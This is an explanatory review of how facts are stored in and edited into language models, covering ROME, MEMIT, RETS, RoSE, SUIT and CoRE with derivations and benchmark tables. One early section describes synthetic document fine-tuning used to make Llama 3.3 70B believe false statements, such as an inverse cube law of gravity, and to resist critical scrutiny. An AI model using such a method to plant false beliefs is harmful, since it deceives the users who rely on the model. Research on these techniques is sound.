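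When Zucchet and colleagues took a model trained on biographies and fine-tuned it on new people, its attention patterns changed little. But its knowledge of the old people deteriorated within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies only partly prevented this. A small network without attention showed similar forgetting, so the researchers attribute most of the damage to changes in the MLPs. These results suggest that fine-tuning reuses the attention learned in pretraining and overwrites facts in the MLPs, but they don't show at which tokens the changed MLPs matter.

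### Writing thousands of documents about one false fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning takes the idea of varied texts much further. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to make Llama 3.3 70B treat false statements as true. For each falsehood, they proceeded as follows:

1. They wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the statement is true, including background and implications.
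2. A language model proposed types of documents, such as news articles and textbooks, and then ideas for individual documents. It wrote and revised 40,000 of them, each about 500 tokens long.
3. They placed the same tag at the start of every synthetic document and added 40,000 ordinary web texts. Without these steps, the model tended to bring up the new fact in unrelated conversations.
4. They trained the model on the mixture with LoRA.

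They tested 24 falsehoods from four categories, one at a time:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the end of the model's training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Obvious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

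The experimenters gave the model related tasks as well as direct questions about the fact. For one false claim, that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false temperature or the real one, and the experimenters excluded answers that did not clearly fit either.

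Fine-tuning on synthetic documents generally worked well on these indirect questions, although less reliably when the falsehood was obvious. Prompting also did well. For each falsehood, the researchers had a language model write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the most effective one. But when they told the models to examine their beliefs critically, or had another model argue against the falsehood, the prompted model often gave it up while the fine-tuned one usually kept it.

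AlphaEdit, the weight editor in the comparison, performed poorly on all three kinds of indirect question. The researchers split each description into single-sentence facts and edited them into the model, but adding more rewordings of each fact did not consistently improve performance. AlphaEdit replaces one object with another for a compact subject, and a statement about the surprisingly narrow result of a vote in Kansas doesn't fit that form well. The results therefore show that AlphaEdit is a poor way to insert a detailed story, but they are weaker evidence of how it handles a simple fact such as a person's birthplace.

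A further experiment kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how varied they were, from only paraphrases of the original description to different documents written from many different instructions. Paraphrases were enough for the model to answer direct questions about the falsehood, and greater variety made little difference there, but it considerably improved answers to indirect questions, which require the model to use the fact. Part of this improvement may have come from documents that stated consequences of the falsehood, rather than from a better representation of the entity.

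Repetition can replace some of the variety when the falsehood is plausible. With the amount of training held constant, the researchers could use far fewer distinct documents without weakening the effect. When the falsehood was an obvious error, using fewer distinct documents made the model less likely to accept it.

### Where fine-tuning puts facts from varied texts

None of these fine-tuning experiments tested whether varied texts move a fact onto the entity's name. Weight grafting can separate effects at the name from effects at the final token, but Nief and colleagues didn't compare fixed and varied texts about the same facts. The main evidence for such a shift therefore comes from probes in models trained from scratch.

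Slocum and colleagues trained probes to distinguish true from false statements using the model's internal vector at the final token in layer 35. After fine-tuning on synthetic documents, the probes usually classified the implanted statement as true and the original fact as false, except when the implanted statement was among the most obviously false. The model has read the whole statement by the final token, so the result doesn't show whether the new information was already present at the entity's name.

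Another measurement suggests that some of the change isn't tied to the name. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on synthetic documents without the tag or the ordinary web texts. They then ran this model and the original on web text unrelated to the implanted fact, and converted the average difference between their vectors into words. Many of the words still concerned that fact. Adding ordinary text to the training data reduced this effect while largely preserving the model's belief in the falsehood.

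## How ROME and MEMIT write a fact at the subject's last token

In fine-tuning, the training process determines which tokens a new fact depends on. ROME and MEMIT instead choose the token in advance. They target the last token of the subject's name, where causal tracing had shown that the MLPs have the largest effect. To make GPT-2 XL answer that Mark Twain was born in Dublin, ROME finds a key vector for Twain, then a value vector that produces "Dublin", and changes one matrix so that the key leads to the value. According to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, a ROME edit takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

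### The key vector

In GPT-2 XL, ROME changes only the output matrix W of the MLP in the 18th layer. To find Twain's key vector k, it runs the model on short texts that end in his name and averages the activations that enter W at "Twain":

k = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + "Mark Twain")

Each xⱼ is a random prefix that the model generated. Averaging helps because the activation at "Twain" varies with the words before the name. With 20 prefixes of 5 or 10 tokens, ROME's overall score on CounterFact (the harmonic mean of efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores) was 89.2, compared with 86.1 without prefixes. Longer or additional prefixes made almost no difference.

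The words "was born in" come after the name, so they can't influence the key. It identifies Twain but contains nothing about his birthplace.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that the choice of the last token also follows from one-way attention, because at an earlier token such as "Mark" the model can't attend to the rest of the name. Diffusion language models, which fill in masked text, let tokens attend in both directions. In one of them, LLaDA-8B, every token of the name provided a usable key, although later tokens worked slightly better on paraphrases.

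### The value vector

ROME next looks for an MLP output at "Twain" that makes the model answer "Dublin". It keeps all weights fixed, replaces the MLP's output at that token with a vector z, and adjusts z by gradient descent for up to 20 steps. The quantity to minimise has two parts:

- the average of −log P("Dublin") after "Mark Twain was born in the city of", with random prefixes in front
- the change in the model's predictions after "Mark Twain is a", measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ)

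The second part is there to keep Twain a writer. The best z becomes the value vector v.

The relation enters the edit only at this step, through the one sentence the model has to complete using v. Later layers might use v as information about Twain's birthplace, but v might also make "Dublin" more likely after almost any question about him. The first part favours neither outcome, and the second part covers only one other prompt.

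### The weight change and the matrix C

The new matrix Ŵ should turn k into v while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible. If the columns of K are the existing keys and the columns of V their values, the problem is to

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk = v

ROME assumes that pretraining has already made W the best least-squares fit to the existing pairs, which means that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier Λ gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ, and therefore

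Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)·k)

The change is the product of a column vector and a row vector, so it has rank one, which gives ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) its name.

The formula depends on the keys that pretraining stored only through C. Nobody can list those keys, so ROME estimates C, up to a constant factor, from 100,000 keys at all kinds of tokens in Wikipedia text. C is an uncentred covariance matrix, so it describes which directions are common among keys. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks the common directions and enlarges the rare ones, so the edit responds mainly to whatever distinguishes Twain's key from the keys of ordinary text.

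### How much of the edit another key receives

The same formula shows what happens at any other key k′, such as the one for "Samuel Clemens" or for another novelist:

Ŵk′ − Wk′ = share(k′) · (v − Wk)

share(k′) = ((C⁻¹k)·k′) / ((C⁻¹k)·k)

The vector v − Wk is the full change that ROME writes for Twain, and the share is the fraction of it that k′ receives. Twain's own key has a share of 1. A key with a share of 0.3 receives 30% of the vector, and the edit has no effect on a key with a share of 0. Shares can also be negative or greater than 1.

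A small example with two-dimensional keys shows why C matters. Let k = (3, 1) and k′ = (3, 0), so that the keys differ only in the second component. Suppose that the first component is large in nearly all keys, with a mean square of 9, while the second is usually close to zero, with a mean square of 0.1. Without C, the share of k′ would be 9/10. With C, it is

(3·3/9 + 1·0/0.1) / (3·3/9 + 1·1/0.1) = 1/11

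or about 0.09. The edit now largely ignores the component that k′ has in common with everything else.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derived this coefficient in *Knowledge in Superposition*. Geometrically, if we first transform all keys by C^(−1/2), which evens out their spread in every direction ("whitening"), the coefficient is the dot product of k and k′ divided by the squared length of k. They calculated it for pairs of facts in models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. Most values were close to zero, but the distributions had heavy tails, so an edit strongly affects a few other facts and barely affects most. Keys overlapped less in larger models.

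A good edit needs large shares for every wording and name that refers to Twain, and small ones for everyone else. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as a minimum similarity for the first group and a maximum for the second, assuming a single attention layer between the edited MLP and the output. Both limits are inversely proportional to the length of v, so a longer v helps the edit reach other wordings but also makes it more likely to disturb other entities.

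In practice the written vectors are large. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) measured a 35-fold increase in the signal at the edited layer of GPT-2 XL after ROME edits, from 0.13 to 4.55. A share well below 1 could therefore be enough to change the answer. The share is how much of the vector a key receives, and the later layers determine how this affects the probability of "Dublin".

### MEMIT: many facts over several layers

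When a developer uses ROME to insert many facts one after another, each edit also changes the outputs for all other keys, including those of earlier edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, found that ROME worked well for up to 10 successive edits in GPT-J but deteriorated from 32 onwards. They designed MEMIT to insert thousands of facts at once.

For one layer, MEMIT puts the new keys into the columns of a matrix K₁ and the required changes in output into the columns of R. The weight change is

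Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sampled keys, multiplied by a number (typically 15,000) that sets how much the old keys count relative to the new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT optimize the same objective. ROME requires the new key to produce exactly v, whereas MEMIT minimizes the squared deviation from v along with the other squared errors.

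The share formula survives this change. For a single new key k, some algebra shows that another key k′ receives the fraction

((C₀⁻¹k)·k′) / (1 + (C₀⁻¹k)·k)

of the required change. Even k receives slightly less than all of it, but the ratio between what k′ and k receive is the same as in ROME. In a larger batch, the new keys also affect one another.

MEMIT spreads each fact across several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first uses gradient descent, as ROME does, to find a target vector for the residual stream at the subject's last token after layer 8. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between the current vector and the target. Because this edit changes the inputs to later layers, MEMIT runs the model again before editing layer 4 to supply a fifth of the remaining difference. This continues until layer 8 supplies the rest. Meng and colleagues spread the change across layers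 because earlier work had found smaller weight changes to be more robust. Each layer has its own keys, so an alias can receive a large share of the change in one layer and a small share in the next.

After 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on efficacy, 88.6% on paraphrases and 73.7% on neighbourhood (similar subjects). ROME, applied 10,000 times in succession, scored about 50% on all three. For small numbers of edits, ROME did better than MEMIT on paraphrases and slightly worse on similar subjects, which Meng and colleagues attribute to ROME's exact constraint.

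### Evidence that the fact belongs to the entity

If writing at the name makes Dublin part of what the model computes about Twain, the model should state the new fact when the prompt is reworded, and its answers about other people should stay the same. In 7,500 separate CounterFact edits of GPT-2 XL, ROME's paraphrase score was 96.4%, and its neighbourhood score was 75.4%, close to the unedited model's 78.1%. Fine-tuning one MLP layer gave a paraphrase score of 87.9% but a neighbourhood score of only 40.4%. Limiting how far each weight could move raised the neighbourhood score to 70.3% but lowered the paraphrase score to 48.7%.

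*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* also reports ROME edits at every combination of layer and token position. Edits in the middle layers at the subject's last token worked best, and edits at other positions lowered the paraphrase score, the neighbourhood score or both.

Free text gives more varied evidence. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he invented the first vaccine, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy and astrophysics. After another edit moved Liberty Island to Scotland, the model placed Loch Lomond nearby, combining the new location with a fact it had already learned. These are selected examples, and some others went less well. After an edit made Microsoft the developer of a Sonic racing game, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

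The high paraphrase score is also easier to achieve than it looks, because CounterFact's paraphrases keep the subject's name exactly as it was in the edit. Only the text before the name can change the key, so the share should stay close to 1 as long as that text has little effect on the key.

### Moving the edit to the end of the question

Running the same editors at another token directly tests how much the name matters. In *Everything Is Editable*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024) placed the edit at the last token of the question, using KEBench, a set of questions with paraphrases.

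| Editor and position | Original question | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, subject's last token | 77.9% | 68.4% |
| ROME, question's last token | 44.1% | 23.6% |
| MEMIT, subject's last token | 74.8% | 64.3% |
| MEMIT, question's last token | 37.6% | 27.1% |

Both editors lost a lot of accuracy even on the original questions. Their accuracy was lower still on paraphrases, and the relative drop was larger when they wrote at the end of the question than at the name. ROME's accuracy on paraphrases was 88% of its accuracy on the original questions when it wrote at the name, but only 54% when it wrote at the end. For MEMIT the figures were 86% and 72%. We would expect this if a fact written at the end of the question depends more on the wording.

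The loss on the original questions may come from the choice of layers. ROME and MEMIT normally edit early or middle layers, where the last token of a question may not yet have received much information about the subject. Their settings suit edits at the subject's name, so the comparison may be unfair to edits at the question's last token.

Deng and colleagues' own editor, UnKE, writes at the question's last token and outperformed strong baselines. It searches for a vector at that token in layer 7 that makes the model produce the whole desired answer. It then trains all of layer 7 to output this vector, while trying to preserve the vectors at the question's other tokens and in a sample of ordinary texts. Because the training also changes the layer's attention, the edit can change what information reaches the last token from the name. Editing at the last token can therefore work, but ROME's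 single change to an MLP matrix doesn't work well there.

### RETS and the cost of writing on the relation

Writing at the name can also change the model's answers about the subject's other relations, which CounterFact's original scores don't measure. "Mark Twain was born in" and "Mark Twain was married to" produce the same key at "Twain", so both prompts receive the full edit. In an example from *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), ROME changes Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese, and GPT-2 XL then also names Shanghai Shenhua as his club instead of FC Barcelona.

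An added test covers other facts about the edited subject. A model passes if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the object from the edit. GPT-2 XL edited with ROME passed only 41.1% of the time. In the other cases, the inserted object was the more probable answer even though the question was about a different fact. The value vector had evidently promoted that object too generally.

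Their editor, RETS, writes at the last token of the relation, which in their prompts is also the final token. It uses a later layer (layer 36 of 48 in GPT-2 XL), where the key contains information about both the subject and the relation. This creates the opposite problem, because other subjects with the same relation now have similar keys. RETS therefore collects such keys in a matrix Kᵣ and replaces C with C + KᵣKᵣᵀ:

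Ŵ = W + Λ((C + KᵣKᵣᵀ)⁻¹k)ᵀ

The larger matrix reduces the shares these other subjects receive. Without it, the score for similar subjects in GPT-2 XL was 35.1%, compared with 68.6% for the full method.

| Model and editor | Paraphrases | Similar subjects | Other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 96.4% | 76.0% | 41.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS | 71.5% | 68.6% | 78.5% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.0% | 79.4% | 48.5% |
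| GPT-J, RETS | 74.2% | 65.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 93.4% | 77.4% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, RETS | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.1% |

RETS protects the subject's other facts much better, but it loses 19 to 25 percentage points on paraphrases and 5 to 14 on similar subjects. It also made generated text more repetitive in both GPT models. The loss on paraphrases fits the prediction for facts that act at the final token. But RETS also edits a different layer from ROME and treats C differently, so the difference in position may not account for the whole loss.

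### Causal tracing doesn't show which layer to edit

ROME and MEMIT edit layers chosen by averaging causal tracing results over many facts. But Hase and colleagues found that in GPT-J, tracing an individual fact was almost useless for choosing which layer to edit. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 16 to 20, but editing still worked.

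ROME's success at almost every layer helps explain this result. In every layer tested except the last, it achieved at least 96% of the maximum possible increase in the new answer's probability, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. The strong effect of layer choice probably comes largely from the difference between the last layer and the rest. However, the conclusion also held for paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, for MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning, and for the tasks of erasing or strengthening a known fact. Across these variants, adding the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation.

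Hase and colleagues' result concerns only the choice of layer. They accept that ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at other tokens.

Depth still matters for rephrased prompts. When He and colleagues edited later layers, the edits often failed on these prompts. They found for 500 facts that the subject's keys in the original and rephrased prompts became less similar between layers 5 and 25, which is a likely reason for the failures.

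### Which components produce the new answer after an edit

Causal tracing examines a model before the edit. Cao and colleagues instead compared GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 7B before and after editing, using about 50 successful and 50 failed edits for each method. At the final token, they measured how much each attention or MLP output c raises the log probability of an answer y when the model adds it to the residual stream h:

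contribution of c = log P(y | h + c) − log P(y | h)

Comparing the edited model with the original then shows which components changed their support for y. Attention in the middle and late layers provided most of the additional support for the new answer, as enrichment predicts. Attention and MLPs together reduced support for the old answer. The MLPs added little support for the new answer in GPT-2 XL and somewhat more in LLaMA 2. *One Mask to Rule Them All* likewise found that attention rose sharply just after the layer that ROME edited.

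But this attribution method can't show at which token the fact entered. It measures contributions only at the final token, so whatever the edited MLP adds at "Twain" counts as a contribution of the attention that later reads it. Attention also contributed most when Cao and colleagues changed no weights and put the new fact into the prompt, along with examples of how to use it. In that case, attention reads the answer from the prompt instead of from an edited name. The method does identify the last step leading to the new answer, which gave Cao and colleagues a target for steering the model without changing its weights.

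## Why an edit can miss when the surrounding text changes

ROME and MEMIT attach a new fact to the key vector at the last token of a name, but that key changes with the words before the name. Attention in the layers below the edit mixes those words into the vector at "Twain", so the edited MLP receives a slightly different key in "Where was Mark Twain born?" than in "Mark Twain was born in". The edit then adds only part of its change, and if that part is too small, the model gives the old answer.

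Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, measured how far the words before a name move its key in a small Qwen model, using 100 facts about one person, John Smith. In sentences such as "John Smith's father is Bob", the keys for all 100 facts were identical. When the relation came first, as in "The name of the father of John Smith is Bob", the keys were 10.5 apart on average. Keys for different people in the same kind of sentence were about 26 apart, so changing a word or two before the name moved the key about 40% as far as changing the person.

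### A nearby key that receives half the edit

The share formula from the previous section gives the fraction of an edit that any other key receives. This fraction can be much lower than the similarity of the two keys suggests. Suppose that keys have two components and that

C = diag(1, 0.01)

so the first component is typically ten times as large as the second. ROME edits the key k = (1, 0.1), and in a different context the same name produces k′ = (1, 0). The cosine between them is 0.995, so they point in almost the same direction. But C⁻¹k is (1, 10), which gives

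share(k′) = (1·1 + 10·0) / (1·1 + 10·0.1) = 1/2

Replacing C with the identity matrix raises the share to 1/1.01, or 99%, but it causes a problem for a third key, (1, −0.1), which belongs to someone else.

| Key | Cosine with the edited key | Share with C | Share with the identity matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1), the edited key | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| (1, 0), same name in another context | 0.995 | 50% | 99% |
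| (1, −0.1), another person | 0.980 | 0% | 98% |

With C, the edit depends heavily on the small second component, the only one that differs between the two people. This limits the edit's effect on the other person, but weakens the edit whenever the context changes that component. With the identity matrix, the edit affects everyone. The formula treats a small difference the same way whether it comes from a change of context or a change of person.

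### Keys drift apart in deeper layers

Each layer of attention gives the preceding words another opportunity to change the vector at the name, which may be why a subject's keys in original and rephrased prompts become less similar with depth. When He and colleagues measured this in GPT-J, the average cosine between them fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. ROME's accuracy on rephrased questions about the edited fact fell too, in both of the sets of facts they tested:

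| Edited layer | First set (240 facts) | Second set (359 facts) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 79.7% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 72.1% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 52.6% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 28.1% |

In a separate test on 100 CounterFact records, the edits at layer 20 made the new object more probable than the old one in 94% of cases when the original wording was kept. A general failure of late edits therefore probably doesn't explain the losses on rephrased questions. Still, two curves that fall together across layers are only indirect evidence, and a cosine ignores C. As the example shows, a key can lose half of an edit at a cosine of 0.995, so almost any share of the edit could remain at a cosine of 0.80.

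### Prefixed keys, bare keys and ROME's collapse

*Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) compared ROME's keys, which are averaged over several prefixes, with keys computed from the prompt alone. Averaging raised the paraphrase score from 88.7% to 95.8% in GPT-2 XL and from 97.0% to 99.1% in GPT-J, and lowered the efficacy score by less than one percentage point.

They made this comparison while investigating why a single ROME edit sometimes destroyed a model. The cause was a bug. ROME's published code used the averaged key k̄ in some parts of the update formula and the bare key kᵘ in others:

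Ŵ = W + (v − Wkᵘ)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̄)·kᵘ)

This usually does little harm, because the two keys are similar. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) independently reports the same bug and explains why it was disastrous for some facts. In the edits that broke GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04, compared with 9.6 in ordinary edits. Dividing by such a small number makes the weight change enormous. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 69 to as much as 26,085 after one edit.

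Nearly all of the facts whose edits broke GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had a single-token subject at the start of the prompt. The first token in a text has nothing before it to attend to, and its key differs from the keys at other positions. In the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, the keys of different first tokens were on average only 0.58 from their common centre, compared with 13.9 for later tokens. When Yang and colleagues put random text before the same subjects, the subjects' keys became normal. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral did not break under these edits because they add a special token at the start of every input, so the subject never comes first, but they did break when that token was left out.

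The obvious repair, using the averaged key throughout, kept the perplexity of GPT-2 XL at about 71 even for the worst facts, but the model then failed to learn them. On the original prompts, which begin with the subject, the edits succeeded in only 5% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 31% in GPT-J. Both figures rose to 100% when the experimenters put one of the editing prefixes before the test prompt. The repaired edit had attached the fact to the key that the subject has in the middle of a text, so it didn't affect the different key that the same word has at the start. Even with the prefix, the edits succeeded on only 17% and 33% of paraphrases.

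These facts are rare, but the bug has probably made ROME look worse at long series of edits than it is. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, the repaired version scored 97.9% on efficacy and 96.2% on paraphrase, compared with 62.4% and 59.1% for the original code.

### Several new facts about one subject

However, a stable key can make edits to the same entity conflict. Suppose a developer wants to change Mark Twain's birthplace, profession and spouse. If the sentences used for these edits all begin with his name, the edits have the same key, but a matrix can produce only one output per key.

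We can work out from MEMIT's formula what happens when a batch contains n facts with the same key k and the required changes r₁ to rₙ. The weight change Δ then gives

Δk = ns/(1 + ns) · (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n, with s = (C₀⁻¹k)·k

If s is large, the first factor is close to 1, so the model receives roughly the average of the required changes, and each fact has only 1/n of its intended strength.

Dong and colleagues found that MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply when it edited as few as two facts about the same subject, and fell below 50% with ten. With 100 facts, it was 27 to 38% across four models, compared with 99 to 100% when every fact had a different subject. Their editor, MEMIT-Merge, searches for a single value vector that makes the model give the right object for each of the subject's new facts. This raised success with 100 facts to between 51 and 71%. One vector can work for many facts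 because the later layers extract different attributes from it depending on the question, as they do with facts learned in pretraining.

The same conflict arises when edits are made one after another. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduced S²RKE, a benchmark with an average of 4.9 facts for each of 4,503 subjects. In series of edits made with ROME, MEMIT and a variant called PMET, the first edit held up much worse when the last edit concerned the same subject than when it concerned a different one. The keys of two edits to the same subject had a cosine similarity close to 1.

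The conflict was milder when Dong and colleagues put the relation before the name, which moves the keys apart. But a key that changes with the relation also changes with the wording, so each fact is presumably harder to retrieve with a differently worded question.

### Questions inside instructions

MEMIT-Merge edits to Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 99% of the time on S²RKE's original statements. When the same facts were rephrased as questions, with instructions such as to answer in a few words, success fell to 75.5%. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) explains this drop by comparing two lengths.

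The first is a tolerance, which they measured by adding longer and longer random noise vectors to the value vector until the model no longer gave the new object a probability of at least 0.9. The tolerance averaged 92.9 for a single edited fact but only 23.3 for several facts merged into one value vector. They attribute the difference to the separate facts pulling the value vector in nearly perpendicular directions during the search, which leaves little room for error around a solution that works for all of them.

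The second length, the deviation, is the length of Δk̃ − Δk, where k is the key in the original statement and k̃ is the key in the question. It measures how much the edit's output changes between the two. The deviation averaged 26.1, above the tolerance of 23.3, even though the keys were similar, with cosines of 0.88 to 0.92 between statements, questions and instructions. Replacing C with the identity matrix reduced the deviation to 17.4, within the tolerance. Liu and colleagues conclude that C, which is meant to protect other facts, magnifies small differences between prompts. The worked example shows the same effect.

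The measurements are better evidence for this than the derivation. The derivation assumes that (C⁻¹k)·(k̃ − k) is about zero, but then the share formula would give k̃ a share of 1, and there would be no deviation to explain.

The comparison of the two lengths is also looser than it looks. When all the edited facts share a key, the weight change has rank one, and the deviation is

|1 − share(k̃)| · ‖v − Wk‖

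The deviation is the length of the part of the edit that does not reach k̃. The tolerance is based on noise in random directions, but losing part of the vector that carries the new facts could do more damage than random noise of the same length. In Llama 3.1 8B, the identity matrix reduced the deviation only from 2.6 to 2.2, still above the tolerance of 1.7.

Their editor, RoSE, combines the identity matrix with a second change. It searches for the value vector using eight wordings of each fact, which increases the tolerance. These are the results for questions inside instructions:

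| Model and editor | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT-Merge | 75.5% | 52.8% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RoSE | 86.7% | 63.8% | 63.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT-Merge | 75.1% | 58.5% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RoSE | 87.3% | 66.9% | 64.8% |

Removing either change lowered the scores for edited facts and paraphrases, so the identity matrix accounts for only part of the improvement. RoSE also needs all the new facts about an entity at once. In Llama, its overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2% after 40.

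Liu and colleagues also suggest why earlier work on single edits didn't report this failure. After an isolated edit, the model tends to produce the new object whenever the subject appears, which explains the edit's high tolerance. This fits ROME's low scores on other facts about the edited subject. Some of the apparent robustness of single edits may therefore come from overfitting.

### Is C redundant?

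Liu and colleagues go further and call C redundant. Keys of different subjects had an average cosine of only 0.04 in Qwen and 0.11 in Llama. With the identity matrix in place of C, a key of similar length receives a share of the edit about equal to its cosine with the edited key, so most other subjects would receive little of it. The scores for unrelated facts support this, since RoSE scored only about half a percentage point lower than MEMIT-Merge.

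However, some subjects can have similar keys even when the average is near zero. The keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" had a cosine of about 0.5. After RoSE edited the model to answer that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16, it gave the same answer for the iPhone 11. MEMIT-Merge, which uses C, produced the same error, and Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that removing C does no extra harm. But this is only one pair, and C may still prevent the error for other subjects with similar keys.

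The scores for unrelated facts can't show this either if the subjects are as different as those in their published example, which checks where Bavaria is after an edit to Imo State in Nigeria. An editor most needs protection for the few pairs of facts that had large overlaps in Hu and colleagues' measurements. The longest series of RoSE edits contained 40, but developers use MEMIT to insert thousands of facts, and small effects on other subjects could add up. The evidence supports replacing C when a developer edits a few facts about one distinctive entity. Replacing it in general would need to be justified by comparing the two matrices on many pairs of similar subjects.

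### SUIT: removing what keys have in common

Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, take nearly the opposite approach and remove from the key whatever it shares with the keys of many other entities. They collected the keys of 10,000 entities and used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the keys' total squared length. If the columns of U are the leading directions, the new key is

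k′ = k − UUᵀk

They chose enough directions to cover 40% of the squared length in Llama 3 and 60% in GPT-J and Qwen2.5.

Their measurements suggest that these shared directions are a major way that edits affect the wrong entities. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 with MEMIT, the shared part of the key accounted for 68% of the weight change's effect on prompts about similar subjects, compared with 28% on the edited prompts themselves. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 81% and 46%, and with SUIT, at most 2%. MEMIT and AlphaEdit had this problem even though both use covariance statistics to protect other facts, which is further reason to doubt that keys are naturally separate enough for editing to work without those statistics.

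SUIT also restricts the change in the residual stream to two directions, one that mainly raises the probability of the new object and one that mainly lowers the probability of the old object. The table below shows how often the models generated the right answer after 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. For similar subjects, the right answer is the one the model gave before the edits.

| Model and editor | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
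|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 88.7% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, SUIT | 99.7% | 90.3% | 74.2% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 98.3% | 95.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-J, SUIT | 99.2% | 94.6% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit | 97.1% | 91.6% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SUIT | 99.2% | 91.6% | 72.3% |

The new key makes edits work less well on paraphrases, though the full method mostly hides this. When the experimenters gave AlphaEdit the new key but kept its ordinary value vector, accuracy on similar subjects in Llama 3 rose from 31.0% to 74.7%, but accuracy on paraphrases fell from 88.7% to 77.9%. We would expect this fall from the worked example. Removing the large first component from (1, 0.1) leaves (0, 0.1), so the key (1, 0), which belongs to the same name in another context, receives none of the edit.

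Adding the restricted value change brought the paraphrase score back up to 90.3%, although that change alone had also lowered it, to 83.8%. It isn't clear why the two changes work so well together. Removing more directions continued to protect similar subjects but eventually weakened the edits. On zsRE, a set of questions, SUIT's paraphrase score was 3 to 4 points below AlphaEdit's in Llama 3 and GPT-J, but above it in Qwen2.5.

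### When the context brings back the old answer

An edit can also fail when the preceding text mentions something related to the old fact. Suppose an edit changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon. If a question about who develops the iPhone comes just before "Tim Cook, who works for", the model may still answer "Apple". Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, built a benchmark called CHED to test this. It takes 21,782 edits from CounterFact and puts a sentence before each prompt. These sentences mention the subject, the old object, the new object, or something that Wikidata links to one of them.

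They also developed an editor, CoRE, which changes MEMIT in two ways. MEMIT's random prefixes begin with common words such as "The" or "Because" and usually have nothing to do with the fact. CoRE instead builds its prefixes from the subject, the old object and the new object. It also adds a penalty to the search for the value vector:

penalty = λ/(LD) · Σₗ Σᵢ<ⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the model's internal vector at layer l after prefix i, L is the number of layers included, D is the length of the vectors, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty favours a value vector that has similar effects after every prefix. It can't stop the key from changing with the prefix, because the layers that compute the key come before the edit.

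These are the success rates in Llama 3 8B after 1,000 edits:

| The preceding sentence mentions | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|
| No preceding sentence | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| The subject | 86.4% | 89.0% |
| Something linked to the old object | 72.7% | 83.1% |
| The old object | 46.4% | 55.4% |
| The new object | 93.6% | 95.1% |

The drop to 46.4% probably overstates the problem. An edit counted as successful only if the model's next 50 tokens included the new object and left out the old one. After a sentence about basketball, a model could call Michael Jordan a soccer player, as the edit requires, and still fail by mentioning basketball later.

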